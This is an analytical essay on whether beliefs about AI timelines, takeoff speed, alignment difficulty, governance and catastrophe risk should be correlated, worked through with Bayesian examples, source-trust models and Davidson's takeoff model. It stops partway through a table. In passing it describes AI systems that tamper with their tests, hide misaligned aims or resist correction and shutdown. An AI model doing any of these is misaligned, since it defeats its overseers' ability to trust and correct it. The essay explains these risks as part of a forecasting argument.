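# Which correlations among AI risk beliefs are logically warranted

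## Which beliefs about AI risk tend to come together, and why ask whether they should?

Debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) involve several questions: when AI will match skilled humans at most cognitive work, how quickly it will surpass them, whether developers can make it pursue the aims they intend, whether governments can cope, and how likely a catastrophe is. People who expect powerful AI within a few years often give pessimistic answers to the other questions too, and their critics often reject all of these views. Some of these beliefs may be good reasons for others, while some may go together only because the same people happen to hold them.

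Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then outpaces its makers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known alternative, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Each co-wrote a new statement of his views, published on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They add that companies are not on track to align such a system, that China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and that the industry should pause. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the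 pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in the technology. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform, and alignment as only one defence among several.

Counted by topic, these are five or six separate disagreements, but the AI Futures Project's own count is closer to one. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group traced its biggest disagreement to the single premise that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

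Narayanan and Kapoor count the disagreements differently, and not quite consistently. In a later guide to their essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe each worldview as a "tight bundle" and warn that mixing the two may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. Yet the same guide separates their economic case, that better AI will not by itself remove the obstacles to adopting it, from their safety case, that people can keep AI under control without aligning it. The two arguments share a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible depending on how one defines it, but otherwise hardly overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can coherently accept one and not the other, which implies at least two disagreements, connected by the shared premises.

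In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both sides signed in late 2025, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment for current systems and that AI should not run critical systems on its own. They disagreed about superhuman AI, which only Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected within the decade. Kokotajlo's side thought that controls on a misaligned system would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, and that alignment would then be indispensable. Much of the apparent disagreement about alignment is therefore a disagreement about what kind of AI will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself, so whether that will happen matters to both sides' views.

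### The beliefs at issue

A *timeline* is a forecast of when some milestone arrives. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, but some forecasters use others. Lifland and colleagues use a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In the guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their timelines slow because they expect effects on society to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. Because these milestones differ, two people can give dates twenty years apart and still agree about everything that will happen inside AI laboratories.

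The meaning of "short" has also changed. In the Asterisk statement of late 2025, the median dates for an especially demanding version of AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for their co-author Thomas Larsen. A year later the same team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to the developer Anthropic. It found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. No figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would have surprised METR, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

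Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that to double the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up researchers' labour by much more than two times, perhaps tenfold, because labour is only one input, alongside computing power for experiments and for training. Kapoor and colleagues instead point to an evaluation in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had produced on their own. Both findings can be true, since AI can speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. In late 2026, then, a short timeline means a year or two until AI can take over AI research. A median date of 2030 or later,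 which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen all still gave a year earlier for their demanding version of AGI, is no longer short by that standard.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level, or from doing some stated share of human tasks, to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months to a year or so, driven by a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which does AI research faster still, until something else runs short, such as computing power or real-world data. A slow takeoff would last many years. Takeoff speed is a separate question from when AGI arrives, since AGI could arrive in 2028 and take a decade to go far beyond human level, or arrive in 2045 and get there within six months.

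*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is a problem because developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. For example, a programming system rewarded whenever its software passes a set of tests might learn to write good software, or it might learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in weak systems, but the worry is about systems capable enough to hide that their aims differ from the intended ones, or to resist correction.

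"Alignment is hard" can mean two things. Intrinsic alignment difficulty is how much work and insight it takes to align a given kind of AI, regardless of how much time there is. Practical alignment difficulty is how likely alignment is to fail given the time, effort and caution actually available. Suppose a system needs five years of patient research to align. It needs that research whether its developer has ten years or six months, but alignment is more likely to fail if the developer has only six months. People who debate the difficulty of alignment without saying which kind they mean can end up arguing about different things.

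Institutional competence covers whether companies, governments and international bodies will notice a danger, agree on a response and enforce it. A person can think governments are competent in general but doubt they will handle AI well, or the reverse.

The *probability of catastrophe*, often written "p(doom)", is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The forum essay *varieties of doom* is by a writer who used to answer "12%" while protesting that the word "doom" combined several different ideas. The number means little without a date and a condition. Two people might agree that extinction is 90% likely *if nobody solves alignment* but disagree about how likely that failure is. If one puts the chance of failure at 10%, this route to extinction contributes nine percentage points to their p(doom). If the other puts it at 60%, it contributes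 54 points.

The last belief is about whether to pause, race ahead or deploy AI in careful steps. This policy preference depends on values as well as the other beliefs, so two people could agree on every forecast and still want different laws.

### A general factor of doom

In November 2022, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, suggested an unflattering explanation for these packages of beliefs, prompted by a survey of climate experts. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) lists nine questions that bear on whether AI ends badly, each related to one of the beliefs above.

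| Question, in paraphrase | Belief it concerns | Pessimistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long until someone develops AGI? | Timelines | Not long |
| How abrupt will the takeoff be? | Takeoff speed | Very |
| How fragile are good values: is a near miss nearly as good? | Intrinsic alignment difficulty | Fragile; a near miss is bad |
| How hard is it to teach an AI a value system? | Intrinsic alignment difficulty | Very |
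| How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, so that it accepts correction and shutdown? | Intrinsic alignment difficulty | Very |
| Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones? | Practical alignment difficulty | No |
| How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment? | Probability of catastrophe, conditional | Very likely |
| How hard is it to design good governance of AI research? | Institutional competence | Very |
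| How hard is it to put that governance into effect and enforce it? | Institutional competence | Very |

Heninger had the impression that many people's answers to these questions are correlated, and he hypothesized that they reason backwards. A person first settles on an overall level of doom, perhaps after thinking hard about one question, perhaps from temperament, and then derives the specific answers from it. He thought people should instead answer each question on its own merits, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the probability of catastrophe. He related the habit to the halo effect, in which one good or bad trait colours a person's view of all the others. The difference he noticed was that the people he had in mind have detailed arguments for every answer, not just a feeling of gloom, and the futures they describe are plausible. He found it odd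 that so few plausible futures got attention, and that those few were almost entirely gloomy or almost entirely cheerful.

This evidence is thin, as Heninger acknowledged: "I don't have any good evidence for this." He called for a proper survey of AI safety researchers. He also granted that some pairs of answers should be correlated, but he expected people to disagree about which ones. For example, someone who sorts the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard" would expect correlations within each group but not between them.

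A footnote to the essay contains a better test than the nine questions. The reader flips a coin to give each question a pessimistic or optimistic answer, then tries to describe a believable future that fits all nine answers. There are 512 possible combinations. If most of them make sense, careful thinkers should hold many different combinations, and a cluster at the two extremes needs explaining. If most of them turn out to be incoherent, people may cluster at the extremes simply because they have noticed this.

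In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's essay, leogao took the second view. Leogao wrote that many of the nine questions are about the same underlying model, and that having many separate arguments does not make every combination of conclusions coherent. Leogao's own answers do not quite fit either view. They lean pessimistic on timelines, takeoff, corrigibility and enforcing governance, but leogao did not expect teaching values to an AGI to be hard and thought good governance would be relatively easy to design. Someone answering from a mood would have had no reason to make those exceptions, though one comment cannot show how people generally answer.

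Kokotajlo also replied there that he was with Heninger "in spirit", but that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and he was surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated. Short timelines leave the world less time to prepare. A fast takeoff leaves it less time to react and developers less time to correct mistakes. He thought timelines and takeoff speeds both depend largely on how much it takes to train an AGI. If it takes more, AGI arrives later and the world gets there more gradually. He acknowledged an effect in the opposite direction but judged it weaker.

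Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive, but it covers little of Heninger's list. The nine questions make thirty-six pairs, and Kokotajlo defended a correlation in only one of them, timelines with takeoff. He also defended the correlation between each of those two and the overall probability of catastrophe, but Heninger's own recommended method would produce that. Suppose a thousand people answer each specific question independently of the others and combine their answers honestly into an overall probability. Their answers will not correlate with one another, but each will still correlate with the total, just as rent correlates with a household's total spending even where it is unrelated to the grocery bill. So a link between short timelines and a high p(doom) is not suspicious. Links between the specific beliefs are, such as between the arrival date of AGI and the fragility of human values, or between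 takeoff speed and the competence of a legislature. When Richard Korzekwa pressed him with further beliefs of this kind, Kokotajlo agreed that they should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff.

Good reasoning requires some clustering of beliefs. A person who became convinced that AI will soon improve itself in a loop, but changed no other belief, would be making a mistake. We should therefore expect pessimism on one survey question to go with pessimism on the next, whether people are answering out of a general mood or reasoning carefully from a shared model of the world. To tell these apart, Heninger proposed asking about matters with no obvious connection. He could find some in climate science, such as how much the Asian monsoon weakens with a degree of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. Comparable pairs are harder to find for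 AI, where the speed of events seems to affect nearly everything else.

Even when two beliefs should be correlated, too strong a correlation can reveal a bias. Someone who read METR's findings and moved their AGI forecast from 2040 to 2028 should probably also change their probability of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's reasons show the direction of that change, but not whether it should be two percentage points or forty, or whether the same person should think any worse of Congress.

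## When does holding one belief give a reason to hold another?

One belief gives a reason for another when learning that the first is true would change how likely the second seems. In symbols, A is relevant to B when P(B|A) ≠ P(B), where P(B) is a person's credence in B (the probability they give it) and P(B|A) is the credence they would have in B after learning A. For example, someone might give a fast takeoff a 30% chance, but raise that to 35% on learning that AGI will arrive by 2028. For that person, the arrival date is slightly relevant to takeoff speed. If their credence would stay at 30%, the two beliefs are independent, and expecting AGI soon is no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

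Relevance always runs both ways. If an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, then a fast takeoff makes an early arrival more likely in the same proportion, whichever causes the other and even if neither does. The condition can therefore show that two beliefs are connected without showing why. The reason matters, because it settles how large the connection is and what would break it. A connection is legitimate if one claim contains the other, if one event changes the chance of the other, if some third fact bears on both, or if a person has taken both beliefs from one source and is unsure how far to trust it. (It can also be negative, as when two possible causes compete to explain one outcome.)

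### When one claim contains or causes another

If AGI arrives by 2028, it will also have arrived by 2035, so nobody can coherently give the earlier date the higher probability. The same relation, called entailment, connects some beliefs that look separate. A misaligned superintelligence cannot cause human extinction by 2040 unless a superintelligence exists by then, so anyone who gives 10% to its existence by 2040 must give at most 10% to extinction by this route. One can check for entailment by trying to describe a world in which the first claim is true and the second false. The first claim entails the second if every such description contradicts itself, but not if the descriptions are merely far-fetched.

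If one belief entails another, the first can't be more probable than the second, but it can be much less probable. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will exist by 2040 can give extinction from it a 1% or 90% chance without contradiction. In a graph of survey responses, entailment should leave only one corner empty, where people doubt that superintelligence will come soon but expect it to kill everyone soon.

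One belief can entail another because of how its terms are defined. For 2027, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher, a system that by definition can replace a company's human researchers. Their forecast therefore includes the automation of AI research, the main ingredient of a fast takeoff. A forecast of "AGI" on a looser definition may not include it. So part of any correlation between predicted dates and predicted takeoff speeds could come from the wording of the questions.

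Two logically separate claims can also be linked causally, when one event changes the chance of the other. For example, a law that requires developers to get a licence before they train large models might delay AGI. The test is to imagine changing only the law, such as by having a court strike it down on a technicality. If AGI would then arrive sooner, the law was a cause of the delay.

This test is stricter than asking whether two things tend to occur together. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains the difference with an example from US politics. Someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then persists. That forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

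The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a warning shot (a visible AI failure short of catastrophe) in the next few years.

| | Chance that Congress passes a licensing law | Chance of catastrophe without the law | Chance of catastrophe with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning shot (80%) | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Warning shot (20%) | 70% | 15% | 10% |

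The law reduces the chance of catastrophe in both rows. But across the two rows combined, that chance is about 7.5% if the law passes and 4.8% if it does not, because the law mostly passes in worlds where AI has already proved hard to control. Someone who learned only that the law had passed should become more worried about AI, but should still be glad of the law. They should use the conditional probability to decide what to believe and only the causal effect to decide what to do.

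Alexander proposes conditioning on more and more background facts, such as whether there is a war or whether the economy was already weak, until only the event in question varies. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 branches, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI one. Checking the answers is harder because nobody can rerun history. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* for this, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. Researchers can't replay the arrival of AGI, so causal claims about it depend more on argument than on records.

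### Common drivers and screening off

Two beliefs can also be connected because a third fact, a common driver, bears on both. For example, Kokotajlo argues that timelines and takeoff speed both depend on how much it takes to train an AGI. Heninger calls the optimistic end of that scale "AGI is simple", which can be read as the claim that AGI needs few new ideas and not much more computing power than developers already have. If that claim is true, AGI would tend to arrive sooner, and fewer obstacles might remain between human-level AI and far more capable systems.

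Suppose Omar gives a probability of 0.2 to AGI being simple. He gives short timelines a probability of 0.8 if AGI is simple and 0.3 if it isn't, and he gives a fast takeoff 0.5 if AGI is simple and 0.25 if it isn't. He sees no other connection between timelines and takeoff speed. His overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 for short timelines and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3 for a fast takeoff.

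Now an insider whom Omar trusts completely tells him only that AGI will arrive soon. Omar thinks early arrival is more likely if AGI is simple, so his credence in simplicity rises from 20% to 40% (0.16 divided by 0.40). His credence in a fast takeoff therefore rises from 30% to 35%. If he had already known that AGI is simple, his credence in a fast takeoff would have been 50%, and the insider's news would not have changed it. For Omar, early arrival is evidence of a fast takeoff only because it is evidence of simplicity.

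In such a case, philosophers and statisticians say that the driver *screens off* one belief from the other. If H is the driver, then P(B|A, H) = P(B|H), and the same holds when H is false. This is also the test for a common driver. If learning A would still change the probability of B for someone who already knew whether H was true, then H is not the whole connection, and there is also a causal link or a second driver.

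Drivers are easy to invent, so it helps to ask which beliefs a proposed driver does not connect. In the comments on Heninger's essay, Korzekwa suggested a "common generator" of pessimism, the view that current research will by default lead to AGI with relatively little warning. This view gives reasons to expect AGI soon, a fast takeoff, difficulty solving alignment, serious consequences if the first attempt fails, and trouble coordinating a response. But Korzekwa could not see how it supports some other opinions that seemed to him to come with these, such as that warning shots will not improve anyone's behaviour at all, that narrow AI is strategically irrelevant, or that computing power will keep getting cheaper on trend.

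A broader driver might cover more of these. Korzekwa suggested "aligning things is difficult, including AI, institutions, and civilizations", but still thought the case for strong correlations was "iffy", which seems right. Heninger pointed out that people disagree about whether AGI will resemble humans. If it does, aligning an AGI may be about as hard as aligning a government. If it is very different, teaching it good values could be much harder than teaching them to people, and experience with governments would be a poor guide. The price of chips has no obvious connection to the difficulty of alignment in either case, and a driver broad enough to explain every pessimistic answer would be hard to distinguish from general pessimism.

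### From one person's beliefs to a whole population's

So far the correlation has been within Omar's own probabilities, between two events he is unsure about. Clustering is a correlation between people, where those with a high credence in A also tend to have a high credence in B. The same driver can produce both correlations, but in very different sizes.

Imagine a group of people who agree with Omar about what would follow if AGI were simple and what would follow if it were not. They disagree only about whether it is. Call person i's credence in the driver h. Let a₀ be the probability of A if the driver is false, and Δa the amount by which the driver raises it; b₀ and Δb are the same quantities for B. Averaging over the two cases gives

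P(A) = a₀ + hΔa  and  P(B) = b₀ + hΔb.

Solving the first equation for h and putting the result into the second gives

P(B) = b₀ + (Δb/Δa) × (P(A) − a₀).

So a difference of one percentage point between two people on A warrants a difference of Δb/Δa points on B. In Omar's figures, Δa is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and Δb is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so each point of difference on A warrants half a point on B. If Ada gives "AGI is simple" 80% and Omar gives it 20%, they should answer as follows.

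| | If AGI is simple | If it is not | Ada (80% simple) | Omar (20% simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Fast takeoff | 50% | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Two people who differ by 30 points on timelines also differ by 15 points on takeoff. Neither based their answers on a mood or inferred one answer from the other.

The insider's news made Omar certain of short timelines but raised his credence in a fast takeoff by only five percentage points. If Ada instead persuaded him of her view of simplicity, he would be only 70% sure of short timelines, but his credence in a fast takeoff would rise by fifteen points. So why someone changes their mind about timelines matters more than how much they change it. If someone moved their AGI date to 2028 because METR convinced them that AI already accelerates AI research, they have learned something that also bears on takeoff.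 They would have less reason to change their other beliefs if they had moved the date just as far on a friend's word.

A high correlation in a survey is weak evidence of bias. Under the formula, if people differ only in h, their answers lie on a straight line and the correlation between them is exactly 1, even though the correlation between short timelines and a fast takeoff within Ada's or Omar's own probabilities is only about 0.09. The correlation between people mainly reflects how much of their disagreement is about one thing. The slope shows whether they link the two beliefs too strongly. If people 30 points apart on timelines were typically 40 points apart on takeoff, differences in h would account for 15 of the 40 points, and the other 25 would need another explanation. No value of h puts the probability of a fast takeoff above 50% or below 25%, so a respondent who gives it 90% has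 some further reason or disagrees with Omar about the conditional probabilities.

People disagree about these conditional probabilities, and they have reasons for their timelines that are unrelated to whether AGI is simple. Suppose two people are equally unsure whether AGI is simple, but one expects a financial crash to cut off funding for several years and thinks the crash would not affect the speed of progress after AGI. The crash gives them a reason to differ on timelines but not on takeoff. Such disagreements scatter the points and weaken the warranted correlation. To estimate the slope, a survey has to ask respondents directly for the conditional probabilities (how likely is a fast takeoff if AGI is simple, and how likely if it isn't?), as well as for their overall forecasts. The same arithmetic extends to five beliefs, with more underlying factors to track.

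### Trusting the same source about two things

Most people get their beliefs about AI from others, since few have worked at a frontier lab and fewer have tried to align an AI system. A reader who gets both a forecast of when AGI will arrive and a view of alignment from Kokotajlo and his colleagues will link the two, and may be right to. If the group's forecasts of AI progress come true, the reader has some reason to trust the group more, and so to move towards its view of alignment, even if the pace of progress has no bearing on how hard alignment is.

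How much reason depends on how trust works. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain and test. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports are random and unconnected with the truth. The listener does not know which. Let r be the listener's credence that the source is reliable, q their prior credence in the claim, and g the chance that an unreliable source would assert the claim anyway. When the source asserts it, the listener's new credence is

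q(r + (1 − r)g) / [q(r + (1 − r)g) + (1 − q)(1 − r)g].

If a claim turns out to be true, trust in its source rises from r to r / (r + (1 − r)g), where g is the chance that an unreliable source would have made the same claim. If r and g are both 50%, one correct claim raises trust to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. If g is only 10%, one correct claim raises trust from 50% to 91%. A correct claim therefore justifies more trust when an unreliable source was unlikely to make it.

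Todd's scoring of forecasts is the best recent test of who has earned such trust. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. AI researchers did better but still underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

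Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had been more bullish than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models passed that score in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put progress on the measures they could quantify at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75%. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a reliable source never makes errors, so one known error reduces trust to zero. Judging real forecasters therefore requires a version with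 degrees of reliability. On any sensible version, *AI 2027*'s record is a reason to trust its authors about AI progress.

But they have earned less credit than a count of their successes suggests. Todd attributes his own early misses largely to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. Benchmark scores and revenue both depended on the answer, so one correct guess about the trend would have made a forecaster look right many times. Anyone who always expects AI to move fast would have made that guess, which means that g in the model was high for them.

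This trust may not fully carry over to alignment, because Todd's results concern capabilities, revenue and the wider economy, and forecasting skill has not transferred well between subjects. Superforecasters earned their name on geopolitics and then did worst on AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the reverse among AI forecasters, who did better on AI than on politics and society. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and it got the size of 2024's largest training run about right. But it wrongly predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo credits this circle of forecasters with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning,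 but nearly all the successes listed concern capabilities and products.

There has been one direct attempt to test whether good forecasters share a view of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. But the accuracy score combined every subject in the tournament, including the price of green hydrogen, which hid a difference between the two groups on AI. Experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters, although the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The result is a good reason not to defer about AI risk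 to whoever forecasts best in general, but it doesn't show whether people who forecast *AI* well also judge AI risk well.

As a rough calculation, suppose a reader gives "alignment is hard" a 30% chance of being true, and a source with a 50% chance of being reliable asserts it. If an unreliable source would assert it half the time whether or not it is true (g = 0.5), the reader should move to 56%. Now suppose the source had first made two correct calls about AI progress. If reliability were the same on both subjects, the chance that the source is reliable would rise to 80%, and the reader should move to 79%. If there is only a 30% chance that judging progress and judging alignment are the same skill, and the record on progress is otherwise uninformative, the chance that the source is reliable on alignment is 59%, and the reader should move to 62%. The two correct calls therefore add 23 percentage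 points when the skill is certainly the same, and 6 when there is a 30% chance that it is. Forecasting skill has so far transferred poorly between subjects, so the smaller figure seems closer to right.

Trust in forecasters could carry over to alignment better if people scored forecasts about alignment itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that nobody can build a track record on AGI directly, because it arrives only once. It recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to forecasters who do well. The same method would work for questions such as how often next year's models will tamper with their tests, or whether a given training method will hold up in a larger model. A good record on those questions would be much better evidence of whom to trust on alignment than even a long record of correctly predicting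 benchmark scores.

All this assumes that the outcome is known, but often it isn't, and people then judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, and it follows from Bayes' rule in the Bovens–Hartmann model. After an assertion nobody can yet check, trust in the source becomes qr / (qr + (1 − r)g). For example, two readers might each think that a source is 50% likely to be reliable and that alignment is 30% likely to be hard. One gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 20%. If the source asserts that AGI will arrive by 2030, the first reader's trust in it rises to 64% and the second's drops to 29%. If the source then asserts that alignment is hard, the first reader's probability for that claim rises to 66% and the second's to 44%.

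They agreed about alignment when they started, but their views on alignment now line up with their views on timelines. This happened even though nothing happened in the world, no argument connected timelines with alignment, and each of them followed the rules of probability correctly. Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither of the two leading models solves this bootstrapping problem, in which a listener has only uncertain beliefs to judge a source by. A belief held on trust can be tested in practice by asking what the source got right, on what subject, and whether anyone has checked.

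### Counting each piece of evidence once

Agreement between sources can be very strong evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses to an unlikely event can deserve more confidence than if they had reported something ordinary, because they are unlikely to have made up the same strange story by coincidence. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, a listener thinks each witness is as likely to be reliable as not, and g is again one half. One witness's report raises the claim's probability to 25%, and reports from six independent witnesses raise it to nearly 99%. If six people only repeat what one witness told them, the probability stays at 25%.

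The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026 falls somewhere between these. All six authors moved to 2027 together, though even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only 50% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. But they moved mainly because of METR's estimate. Their agreement is some evidence that the estimate implies an early date, since any of the six could have objected to the inference. It is no evidence that the estimate itself is correct, because a mistake by METR would affect all six judgements. A reader who had already moved their date after reading METR should move it only a little further after reading the update.

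One person can make the same error alone. Suppose METR's findings raise Omar's credence that AGI is simple from 20% to 50%. His credence in short timelines should then go from 40% to 55%, and his credence in a fast takeoff from 30% to 37.5%. He might then raise the takeoff figure again because his timelines are now shorter. That would be a mistake, because short timelines are evidence for a fast takeoff only by being evidence that AGI is simple, and he has already taken simplicity into account. Each step would sound reasonable, yet he could keep updating back and forth between takeoff and timelines, becoming more confident without learning anything new.

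## Do short timelines imply a fast takeoff or a slow one?

In Omar's case, short timelines were evidence of a fast takeoff because one factor, whether AGI is simple, affected both. In reality, at least one other factor affects both, and it makes short timelines evidence of a slow takeoff. If AI starts helping researchers long before it can replace them, AGI should arrive sooner, but takeoff also begins earlier and lasts longer. So short timelines can be a reason to expect either a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on why they are short.

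### Sooner than what?

The best-known argument that a slower takeoff makes AI's impact arrive earlier is in Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and he thought that this would already transform the economy and military power. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On this view, a slow takeoff gives AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the slow takeoff as in a sense the faster one, because its curve is higher at every point when both are drawn on the same graph.

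The curves only look like this if both reach superintelligence on the same date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected a fast takeoff, objected to this assumption when he and Christiano debated the post in 2021. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's big effects to come later. He would start the slow curve shortly before the fast one peaks and have it peak some time afterwards. He also rejected Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year. Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the economy would grow at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

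Christiano and Yudkowsky were answering different questions. Christiano took the date of superintelligence as given and asked what the years before it would look like, while Yudkowsky started from the present and compared what two kinds of people expect. Both can be right, but neither answer helps someone who has just learned that AGI is coming soon infer how fast takeoff will be. That requires a model in which both the date and the speed can vary.

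### Davidson's two results

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published such a model in 2023. It measures the difficulty of AGI by the amount of computation needed to train it. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs). Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the model tracks *effective compute*, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

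Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do 100% of them. He guessed that the first milestone needs 10,000 times less effective compute than the second. AI counts as able to do a task once a company could profitably automate it with less than a year's work, whether or not any company has done so.

The length of takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years and a 100-fold gap in two. Davidson expected it to grow more than fivefold a year at that stage, and possibly a hundredfold, because investment accelerates in the model once AI can do about 6% of tasks and because AI takes over some of the research. He guessed that by the 20% mark AI would make AI research about 1.3 times as fast, or 1.8 times if it could already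 do 40% of research tasks. In his simulations, this feedback loop shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. With his preferred settings, AI reaches the 20% mark around 2036 and the 100% mark by 2040.

Davidson also worked out what he would believe if AGI were 100,000 times easier to train. These were his probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming AGI arrives this century.

| Computation needed to train AGI (2020 algorithms) | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
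|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Easier AGI means a faster takeoff mainly because the 20% milestone lies somewhere between today's AI and AGI, so if AGI is not far away, the milestone cannot be far below it. Growth is also likely to be faster if AGI comes early. Much recent progress has come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training AI, which companies can do only until they run out of chips to divert. If AGI is hard, they may run out before takeoff starts, and chips themselves may be harder to improve by then.

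Davidson also held the difficulty of AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP and changed only the gap. With a wide gap, AI that can help with research arrives long before AGI and brings AGI forward. With a narrow gap, researchers do nearly all the work themselves until shortly before AGI. He found that narrowing the gap enough to make takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years. Takeoff, which starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, must therefore start five years later.

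This is a version of Christiano's claim, but with the difficulty of AGI fixed instead of its date. Difficulty therefore does not screen off timelines from takeoff speed. Someone who knew how hard AGI was could still learn something about takeoff from its arrival date, and an early date would suggest a slow takeoff. An example with invented numbers, which keeps Davidson's trade-off of two years for three, shows how the two results fit together.

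| | Useful AI comes early (wide gap) | Useful AI comes late (narrow gap) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easier | AGI in 2030, after a 3-year takeoff | AGI in 2033, after a 1-year takeoff |
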